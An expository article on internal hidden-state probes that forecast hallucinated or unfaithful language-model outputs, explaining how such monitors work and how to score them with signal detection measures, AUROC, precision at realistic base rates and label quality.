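# Scoring internal monitors that forecast unfaithful outputs of language models

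## What an internal monitor is and what it forecasts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they are wrong. Researchers call the incorrect output hallucination and catch it with methods such as looking up the facts or sampling many answers to one question and comparing them. An internal monitor instead takes numbers that the model computes while processing text, reduces them to one score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Some monitors do this before the model starts writing, so their alarm is a forecast that the answer will be wrong.

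The approach needs little compute because nobody has to retrain the language model, as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) points out. The only part that needs training is a small classifier called a probe, which together with its threshold makes up the monitor. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that published accuracies for such probes commonly lie between 80 and 90 percent, but adds that high accuracy alone is not evidence that the model's internal state carries any knowledge of its own errors.

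### From prompt to score

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard architecture, the stack has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). In each layer, an operation called attention adds to a token's vector a mix of information from that token and the ones before it, weighted toward the more relevant tokens. A small neural network then processes the result and adds its own output to the vector.

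In these models, each word can attend only to itself and the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide". The vector for "it" may therefore carry information about both the chicken and the road.

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of a prompt has hidden states that can draw on the whole prompt. The model also uses the last token's final hidden state to compute its probabilities for the first token of the answer. Most monitors that forecast read the hidden states of this last token. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, Kazei saves the last token's vector at 29 depths (the input to the first layer and the output of each of the 28 layers). Each vector has 2,048 numbers,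 for a total of about 59,000 per question.

A linear probe turns one such vector, h, into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies the logistic function σ, which turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a toy hidden state of three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.4) and b = −0.3, gives a sum of 0.4 and a score of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm.

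Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, sets the weights using prompts whose answers someone has already marked as good or bad. A probe with 2,048 weights and only 784 questions to fit could learn chance patterns in the sample, so Kazei first compresses each vector to 16 numbers, along the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and tests each probe on questions left out of its fitting. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found that the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end of the network; for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B it was typically layer 25. Kazei warns that the best result from trying 29 layers will look slightly better than a simple baseline even when the hidden states contain no signal.

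The probe is restricted to a weighted sum, although a larger network would fit more patterns. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a linear probe can recover only what the hidden state already encodes in a simple form, whereas a probe with several layers might compute the answer itself. Even when a linear probe succeeds, the language model may not use the information that the probe picks up.

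### Factual errors and unfaithful outputs

An output can be wrong in two ways. A factual error is a false claim about the world. For example, one of Kazei's test questions is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and Qwen3-1.7B confidently names an actor other than the winner, Rod Steiger. An unfaithful output contradicts the text that the user supplied or lacks support in it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019.

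That summary is both unfaithful and factually wrong, since the agency did approve the vaccine. But an output can have just one of these faults when the supplied text is itself false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Mars" is faithful to the document but false, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful. A monitor for factual errors should therefore flag only "Mars", and a monitor for unfaithful outputs should flag only "Paris". This means a good score on one task is not, on its own, evidence of skill at the other.

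Such cases can arise in practice because many products have a model answer from documents that a search retrieves, and those documents may be outdated or fabricated. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) tests this situation with a benchmark of 4,900 problems. Some of its passages are deliberately counterfactual, so a model can stay faithful only by stating something untrue. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

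Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had to choose between earlier authors who measured factuality against world knowledge and others who measured it against the source text, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Bang and colleagues call an unfaithful output an "intrinsic hallucination" and do not count every factual error as a hallucination. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer outdated but not hallucinated, because it agrees with the training data. The same answer would count as a hallucination if the term covered all factual errors as well as unfaithful outputs. A separate literature uses "unfaithful" for written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

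### Before, during and after the answer

A monitor can make its earliest reading after the model has processed the prompt and before it has produced any output. Mrykhin and Malykh call this the "to-be-generated" setting. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) lists what an operator can do at this point: decline to answer, retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, or send the question to another model. The operator can still do any of these later, but only after spending compute on at least part of an answer that may be discarded.

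The drawback is that models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on another. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in both runs, so a probe that sees only this state cannot tell the two answers apart. It can at best estimate how often the model goes wrong on that prompt.

A monitor can also score an answer while the model is generating it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token of long answers to find invented names, dates and citations. Often only a small part of a phrase is wrong, perhaps the last digits in "born in 2002", so they give each name or date the highest score among its tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, their linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for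 a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is chance. Such a monitor can stop an answer midway, though the user may already have read part of it.

The last option is to wait for the complete answer. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes an early example, SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which reads the last layer at the final token. *Grounding Probes* feeds the finished response to a second model and averages that model's hidden states over the response alone. It leaves out the passage and question tokens because a faithful and an unfaithful response to the same passage share them, so they cannot help separate the two. A monitor that reads before the answer can use only those shared tokens.

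### Who decides that an answer was wrong

Fitting and scoring a probe both require a verdict on each answer, called a label. Researchers have the model answer a few thousand questions, label the answers, fit the probe on some of them and compare its scores with the labels on the rest. This measures how well the probe agrees with the labels. If the labels are poor, a probe can score well by predicting the grader's mistakes, and a good probe can get a low score.

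The grading method that takes the least compute is string comparison. Mrykhin and Malykh count a trivia answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Under that rule, a correct answer in different words is marked wrong, and "it was not Rod Steiger" is marked correct when the reference is "Rod Steiger". Other studies use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and mark an answer as hallucinated if the overlap is too small. Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept an answer if it contains the reference, or if it meets one threshold for overlap and another for similarity of meaning, which a separate model estimates.

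A second approach is to use a language model as the judge. Kazei has Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers as correct, wrong or a refusal. As a check, Google's Gemini with web search graded the same 784 answers. Its grades agreed fairly well with Qwen's (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), although Gemini was stricter. Obeso and colleagues used Claude with web search, and a human annotator agreed with its labels in 84 percent of 50 cases. When they planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the same labelling procedure caught 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged names and dates. The probe's AUROC of 0.87 depends on labels of about that quality.

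Human annotators are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they are too expensive to label everything. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had three people grade each of 200 answers, then compared their verdicts with those of two automatic graders, a model judge and ROUGE. The agreement score was 0.723 for the model judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two automatic graders disagreed, so the gap between their scores is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

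It can still be large enough to change what a detector appears to achieve. The same study tested a simple detector that flags answers whose words the model itself rated as improbable. On answers by the open model Mistral-7B to questions from Google searches, the detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from the model judge, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. (The paper reports a drop of 45.9 percent, which is relative to the lower figure; the drop from the starting value is 31 percent.) Better labels can also raise the score. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the same detector rose from 0.733 to 0.789. In the worst case, label errors reverse a study's finding.

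Even with a perfect grader, someone has to decide how to count refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026), a detector that also relies on a model judge, groups it with the correct answers. Of Kazei's 784 answers, 402 were wrong and 147 were refusals, so 70 percent of the outputs are bad under the first rule and 51 percent under the second. A probe's ability to predict refusals improves its score only under the first rule.

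Some tasks can be labeled without interpreting the wording of an answer. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) labels each program by running it against the task's unit tests.

### What else can produce a good score

When the labels are sound, a monitor may score well because the hidden state holds information about whether this model is about to fail on this question, as its builders hope, or because the hidden state encodes the prompt and some questions are hard for any model. In the study of code, a probe reading the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. The probe clearly uses information beyond length, but length is only one of many visible signs of a hard task. Kazei set a tougher baseline with classifiers that could use the words, topic and expected difficulty of each question.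 Adding the hidden state improved accuracy in predicting correct answers on Qwen3-1.7B by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise.

The choice of threshold can also make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor that raises an alarm on every prompt catches every bad answer, so a report that a monitor catches 95 percent of errors means little without its false alarm rate. An evaluation has to separate the monitor's sensitivity (d'), which is how far apart the scores of good and bad cases lie, from its criterion, which is where the builder put the cut-off.

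A monitor's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases it is scored on. Kazei set aside the correct answers and kept the 549 wrong answers and refusals, 73 percent of which were wrong answers. A monitor that labels every case a wrong answer would be 73 percent accurate on that set, but only 50 percent accurate on a set with equal numbers of wrong answers and refusals.

The benchmark can also give a probe a shortcut. A common design mixes easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training data end. Nearly all the errors then fall on the recent questions, and a probe can do well by detecting a year such as 2025 in the prompt. Kazei added obscure older questions to break the link between recency and error. A probe that stops working when the questions change may be relying on such a shortcut. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes for Google's Gemma 3 12B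 on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. The AUROCs were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.57. Their probes for Qwen3-8B had reached 0.70 to 0.78 when trained and tested on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the datasets may differ too much in answer format and type of error for probes to transfer. Still, if the probes had found a general sign that a model is about to be wrong, they should have scored higher on the third dataset.

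## Scoring a monitor: discrimination, threshold and base rate

Signal detection theory separates how well a detector distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily it raises an alarm. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses in medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury decisions. They also report that a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out in 1949 that radiologists sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same X-ray. This was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to report a problem.

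The theory calls one kind of case the signal and the other noise. For a monitor, the signal is a case where the output will be bad.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

If the output is bad, an alarm from the monitor counts as a hit and no alarm counts as a miss. If the output is good, an alarm is a false alarm and no alarm is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the fraction of bad outputs for which the monitor raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate F is the same fraction for good outputs. Because each rate is calculated within one group, a change in how common bad outputs are does not by itself change either rate.

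Suppose the monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for good outputs and 1.19 for bad outputs. These scores can be the probe's weighted sums before the logistic function, which changes their spacing but not their order. The two distributions overlap heavily, so any threshold misclassifies some outputs. A threshold of 0.35 gives H = 0.80 and F = 0.36. Raising it to 1.64 lowers F to 0.05 but also lowers H to 0.32.

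An evaluator usually knows H and F and wants to work back to the curves. The function z does this by converting a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Two formulas follow:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the means to the threshold, and it is negative for a lenient threshold with many alarms and positive for a strict one. At the lower threshold, d' is 0.84 + 0.35 = 1.19 and c is −0.25. At the higher threshold, d' is again −0.45 + 1.64 = 1.19, but c is 1.05.

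Researchers have begun to apply the same formulas to language models' decisions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5 and two other models sort sentences into two classes, such as spoken or written. The prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's c was below −0.6 or above 0.6, depending on which answer the warning named. In a few comparisons d' changed too, once by 41 percent, so a prompt meant to move only the threshold can also affect discrimination. An internal monitor avoids this problem because its operator can move the threshold without changing the scores.

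### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F at every possible threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the corner where the monitor never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. The curve for a monitor with no skill follows the diagonal between these corners, and a better monitor's curve bows further toward high H and low F. AUROC is the area under this curve.

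Since AUROC is also the chance that a random bad case outscores a random good one, it follows from d' when both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two such scores is then also normal, with a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. For d' = 1.19 this gives Φ(0.84) = 0.80. The conversion also runs the other way, d' = √2 · z(AUROC), and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses it to score how well language models tell AI-written texts from human ones. AUROCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 correspond to a d' of 0.74, 1.19 and 1.81.

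Converting AUROC to d' can make modest results easier to compare. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scores finished answers by how far their hidden states lie along a line from wrong answers to right ones. It reports an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer. Under the equal-width assumption, those are d' values of 0.71 and 0.28. The hidden-state method is clearly better, but its average scores for right and wrong answers are less than one standard deviation apart.

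AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, but it does depend on which cases are compared. The test set of *Grounding Probes* contains summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. With all three pooled, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the model whose hidden states it read. The highest AUROC on any single task was 0.880, and the range on summaries was 0.770 to 0.838. If one task produces more unfaithful outputs than another, a detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by giving higher scores to everything from that task. MiniCheck, a text-based checker, had an AUROC of 0.663 on the pooled set but only 0.490 to 0.605 on individual tasks.

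### Unequal spreads and extreme rates

The formulas for d' and AUROC assume that the scores of good and bad outputs spread equally widely. To check this, an evaluator computes H and F at several thresholds and plots z(H) against z(F). If both curves are normal, the points lie on a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the good outputs' scores divided by that of the bad outputs' scores. A slope of 1 supports the simple formulas. For other slopes, a measure called d_a replaces d':

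d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

It divides the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations, and AUROC is then Φ(d_a/√2).

The difference can matter a great deal at strict thresholds. A monitor can also have an AUROC of 0.80 but a slope of 1.6, which means that scores are more spread out for good outputs than for bad ones. At F = 0.05, this monitor catches only 15 percent of bad outputs, compared with 32 percent for the equal-width monitor, because the long upper tail of the good scores requires a higher threshold. The simple formula gives it a d' of 0.60 at that threshold and 1.38 at the threshold where F is 0.36, although its scores are the same in both cases.

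*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports slopes that far from 1. Three open models answered factual questions, and the score was the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 with a correct answer as the signal. If a wrong answer is the signal instead, the slopes become their reciprocals, about 1.2 to 1.9. (The paper's formula for d_a multiplies z(H) by s, which is correct only if s is the reciprocal of the slope.) These scores come from the probabilities of finished answers, so hidden-state scores may behave differently, but the results are a reason to check their slopes.

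A fitted d_a is reliable only if the assumed curves fit the data well. Cacioli concludes from d_a that Mistral-7B (1.97) separates right answers from wrong ones better than the chat version of Llama-3-8B (1.39). But the order reverses when AUROC is computed directly from the data, with no assumption about the shape of the curves: 0.713 for Mistral and 0.773 for Llama. Normal curves with a d_a of 1.97 would have an AUROC of 0.92. Cacioli acknowledges that the Mistral estimates depended strongly on how the analysis grouped the scores into bins. When the two measures disagree like this, the directly computed AUROC is safer to report.

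When H or F is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. This happens easily in small tests, and at a 2 percent base rate even 1,000 prompts contain only about 20 bad outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts and 1 to both the bad-output and good-output counts. If a monitor catches 50 out of 50 bad outputs and raises 10 false alarms on 100 good ones, H becomes 50.5/51 and d' is about 3.6. With ten times as many cases and the same raw rates, d' is about 4.2, so a very high d' from a small test partly reflects the size of the test.

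### One monitor on 10,000 prompts

A user who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the base rate as well as on H and F. If π is the base rate,

precision = H·π / [H·π + F·(1 − π)]

If the equal-width monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 runs on 10,000 prompts and 30 percent of the outputs are bad, there are 3,000 bad outputs to catch and 7,000 good ones that can cause false alarms. If 2 percent are bad, there are 200 bad outputs and 9,800 good ones. The lenient threshold has a hit rate (H) of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.36, and the strict one has H = 0.32 and F = 0.05.

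| Base rate | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Lenient | 2,400 | 600 | 2,546 | 49% | 69% | 0.60 |
| 30% | Strict | 974 | 2,026 | 350 | 74% | 76% | 0.45 |
| 2% | Lenient | 160 | 40 | 3,564 | 4% | 64% | 0.08 |
| 2% | Strict | 65 | 135 | 490 | 12% | 94% | 0.17 |

Precision ranges from 4 to 74 percent, although d' is 1.19 and AUROC is 0.80 in every row. A developer who tests the strict threshold at a 30 percent base rate can truthfully report that three alarms in four are correct, but a customer whose model goes wrong on 2 percent of prompts would find that about one alarm in eight is correct with the same threshold.

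The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of a bad output before the alarm multiplied by H/F, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. At a 2 percent base rate, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 49, so half of alarms are correct only if H/F is 49. The ratio is 2.2 at the lenient threshold and 6.5 at the strict one. If the curves stay normal far out in their tails, this monitor reaches a ratio of 49 only at a threshold so strict that it catches fewer than 2 of the 200 bad outputs.

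A monitor with low precision can still be useful. At a 2 percent base rate, the strict threshold produces 555 alarms, and a person who checks them all finds 65 bad outputs. Checking 555 prompts at random would find about 11. Whether the other 490 checks are worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### What other measures mix together

Accuracy, the share of all prompts on which the monitor is right, combines d', the threshold and the base rate in one number. At a 2 percent base rate, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 98 percent accurate, though it catches no unfaithful outputs. Both versions of the monitor in the worked example are less accurate. Even at a 30 percent base rate, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 70 percent accurate, slightly more than the worked example with the lenient threshold.

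F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate. It ignores correct rejections, so a monitor cannot score well by never raising an alarm, but it varies with the threshold and the base rate. In the table, the lenient threshold has the higher F1 at a 30 percent base rate, and the strict threshold has the higher F1 at 2 percent. At 30 percent, raising an alarm on every prompt gives an F1 of 0.46, just above the strict threshold's 0.45. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviewed 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one to fail both.

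The best probe in *Grounding Probes* had an F1 of 0.763 on a test set in which 34.9 percent of the responses were bad. For two of the six models that wrote those responses, the base rate was near 10 percent and F1 was about 0.40. The lower base rate can explain much of this drop. A detector with a hit rate (H) of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.15 in both settings would fall from an F1 of 0.77 to 0.51. The remaining gap suggests that H or F was also worse for those two models.

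Calibration error measures a different property, whether a forecast of 20 percent comes true 20 percent of the time. The usual version sorts the forecasts into bins, compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of outputs that were bad, and averages the gaps. Cacioli points out that a system that cannot discriminate at all can still be perfectly calibrated. For instance, if 2 percent of outputs are bad, a monitor that gives every prompt a 2 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A system can also discriminate perfectly and be poorly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who is 100 percent confident in every correct answer and 99 percent confident in every wrong one. Those ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but they are very poorly calibrated.

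Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose the worked monitor is calibrated at a 30 percent base rate and gives a prompt a 50 percent risk. At a 2 percent base rate, the same score means a risk of about 4.5 percent, if the score curves for good and bad outputs stay the same. Training choices can have a similar effect. *Grounding Probes* and *Represented but misread* both fitted their probes with balanced class weights, which make the two classes count equally however rare one is. Such a probe tends to learn probabilities suited to a population where half the cases are bad.

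The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, so lower scores are better. It reflects both discrimination and calibration, and according to *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024), its range also depends on the base rate. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 when half of the outputs are bad and 0.0196 when 2 percent are bad. The second score is much lower, although neither forecast distinguishes bad outputs from good ones. Dividing a monitor's Brier score by the score of this base-rate forecast makes the result easier to interpret.

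### Precision of citation checkers at low base rates

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how far precision can fall outside a benchmark. Scientific conferences have begun to screen submissions for references that a language model invented, and *HALLMARK* tests the tools that do this on 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and some fabricated or altered. Most of the tools are language models that read the entry and give a verdict, and others look it up in databases. None is a hidden-state monitor, but the formula for precision depends only on H, F and a base rate, so it applies to these tools too.

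About 54 percent of the entries in the main public test set are hallucinated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6 percent of those and wrongly flagged 15.4 percent of the valid ones, for a precision of about 87 percent. With the same two rates, precision would fall to 71.6 percent at a 30 percent base rate, 10.7 percent at 2 percent and 2.9 percent at 0.5 percent.

Kim and colleagues treat 2 percent as a realistic rate for a conference, but the true rate may be lower. The detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That is about 1 percent of papers, and the share of fabricated references would be lower still because a paper has dozens of references. GPTZero may have missed some, however.

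The table below gives results for five checkers. H, F and precision come from Kim and colleagues, and d' and H/F follow from H and F.

| Checker | H | F | d' | H/F | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 1.58 | 9.5 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 2.34 | 5.9 | 10.7% |
| Lookup of the entry's DOI | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.94 | 5.1 | 9.4% |
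| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 1.21 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 2.6% |

Gemini has the highest precision, although Opus has a much higher d'. Gemini flags few entries, so it rarely flags a valid reference but misses more than half of the hallucinations. If the equal-width model holds and Opus could use a threshold strict enough to lower F to 0.05, it would still catch about 75 percent of the hallucinations, with a precision near 24 percent. Ranking the tools by precision alone would hide that possibility. The simple DOI lookup has the lowest F, but its precision is below that of Opus because it catches so few hallucinations.

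F is unstable. In a test on 150 entries, Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. When they ran Opus 4.7 again in September 2026, its false-alarm rate was 0.154, up from 0.072 in May. At a low base rate, doubling F almost halves precision if H stays the same.

### What a report on a monitor should state

The first number to report is AUROC, with a confidence interval. A common way to compute the interval is the bootstrap, which draws thousands of test sets from the original with replacement, recalculates the AUROC on each and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026), a free Python package, computes d' and c and offers bootstrap intervals. If several cases come from one source, such as many answers to the same prompt, the bootstrap should draw them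 as a group, as *Represented but misread* does with the cases from each source text.

When bad outputs are rare, their number largely determines the width of the confidence interval. For an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.83 if 300 outputs are bad, and from about 0.70 to 0.90 if only 20 are. The interval does not account for choices that developers made after seeing the test results. *Grounding Probes* reports that its developers scored about 944 configurations on its test set. They estimate that choosing the best of 84 combinations on the same data inflated AUROC by only 0.002 and F1 by 0.007.

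A report also needs H and F at a threshold that the developers fixed before they looked at the test data. Otherwise they can pick whichever threshold suits that sample. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) chose its detector's threshold to keep false alarms at or below 30 percent, and reports hit rates of 66, 69 and 88 percent on three sets of questions. The common limit on F makes the three hit rates easy to compare. If F is at that limit, precision at a 2 percent base rate would be between 4 and 6 percent.

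A report should also give the base rate in the test set and the precision at the base rate expected in use. If the expected rate is uncertain, a range is better than one figure; *HALLMARK*, for example, covers base rates from 0.5 to 30 percent. The medical guidance on the 32 measures also recommends, among other things, a calibration plot and a plot of the forecasts for each outcome. For the worked monitor, a minimal statement might read: "AUROC 0.80 (95 percent interval 0.77 to 0.83) on 1,000 prompts, 30 percent of them with bad outputs; H = 0.32 and F = 0.05 at a threshold chosen on separate data; expected precision 12 percent where 2 percent of outputs are bad."

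## Forecasting a prompt's error rate before the first word

*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) is an early study of such forecasts across many kinds of task. Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hidden state of a query's last token in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to forecast whether the response would be a hallucination. The 15 kinds of task included question answering, translation and summarization.

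The labels came from three automatic measures: ROUGE-L, a classifier that checks whether a text supports the response, and QuestEval, which compares texts by asking questions about them. A response counted as faithful if the classifier found support and the other two scores were above their medians. It counted as hallucinated if the classifier found no support and both scores were below their medians. Responses with mixed results got no label, so the test left out borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to forecast. The labels also penalized legitimate differences from the reference. Title writing had the highest hallucination rate, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single correct title.

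The forecasts were right 84 percent of the time on average, with 74 percent on dialogue and 96 percent on number conversion. Number conversion also had the lowest hallucination rate, so the base rate may explain part of that accuracy. A forecast took 0.05 seconds, while generating a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was much less useful, because the answer was nearly always yes.

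The forecasts did not transfer well between tasks. A network trained on question answering was 65 percent accurate on translation, and one trained on translation was 37.5 percent accurate on question answering. Hidden states from a different model, Mistral-7B, forecast Llama's failures on question answering almost as well as Llama's own hidden states did (81.0 against 82.6 percent), so the network may partly be detecting how difficult a question is.

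### Why one answer makes a poor label

The label for detectors of this kind usually comes from a single answer generated by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Mrykhin and Malykh also label each answer yes or no, even for probes that read before the answer exists. But if a product samples its answers, one greedy answer can be misleading about how often the model goes wrong.

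Suppose a model gives the right name with probability 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 evenly over ten wrong names. The greedy answer is right, so the prompt is labeled "good", although 70 percent of sampled answers are wrong. The opposite can happen when a correct answer has many wordings. If one wrong answer has probability 0.20 and eight correct wordings have 0.10 each, the greedy answer is wrong, although only 20 percent of sampled answers are wrong. Repeating greedy decoding does not reveal the error rate, because it gives the same answer every time.

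Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore train their probe to forecast an error rate. For each prompt they sample N = 10 answers at temperature 1 and use the share that is wrong as the label, which they call a soft target:

ŷ = (number of wrong answers) / N

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If 3 of the 10 answers are wrong, ŷ is 0.3.

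If the samples are independent and every answer is either right or wrong, ŷ is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate p, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same right-or-wrong results has a lower variance. The proof uses the fact that the number of wrong answers contains all the sample's information about p. The estimate is still noisy, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 0.14 when p is 0.3 and N is 10. The proof also assumes correct grading. If the grader regularly rejects a valid wording, more samples will not remove the resulting bias.

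An earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), sampled 30 answers per question and trained a model to forecast the share it would get right. That work retrained the whole language model together with an added output, whereas Miftakhova and Zaytsev train only the probe.

If a product always uses greedy decoding, its developers need to know whether the greedy answer will be wrong, rather than how often sampled answers would be. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, treat sampled and greedy success as separate targets. On competition mathematics, the rank correlation between their probes' forecasts and the sampled success rates was 0.40 to 0.64, depending on the model. They suggest that greedy results are easier to forecast than a majority vote over five samples, because greedy decoding removes some noise, but their results are mixed.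 Of three models, one had a clearly higher AUROC for greedy answers (0.84 against 0.76), another had a clearly lower one (0.68 against 0.85), and the third showed almost no difference.

The temperature matters for the same reason. A probe trained on errors at temperature 1 may misestimate the risk for a product that samples at 0.7. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not test such a mismatch.

### How the attention probe computes a risk

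The probe reads the hidden states of all n prompt tokens at one layer, h₁ to hₙ, and combines them into a single vector. A plain average would give an unimportant word as much weight as the name the question is about, so an attention probe learns the weights. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) introduced this design for reading an answer during generation, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev apply it to the prompt.

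The probe learns a vector q of the same length as a hidden state. Multiplying q and hⱼ number by number and adding the products gives token j a relevance score, q · hⱼ. The probe then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

With three tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (rounded). If q were all zeros, every token would have the same weight and the result would be a plain average. The weighted hidden states add up to one vector, and a linear probe turns that into a forecast p̂ of the error rate:

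ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

p̂ = σ(w · ĥ + b)

Training adjusts q, w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the M training prompts:

L = −(1/M) Σᵢ [ŷᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − ŷᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

For a prompt with ŷ = 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and an overconfident 0.05 has a loss of 0.93. If the same prompt were instead labeled 0 because its greedy answer was right, the loss would keep falling as the forecast approached zero.

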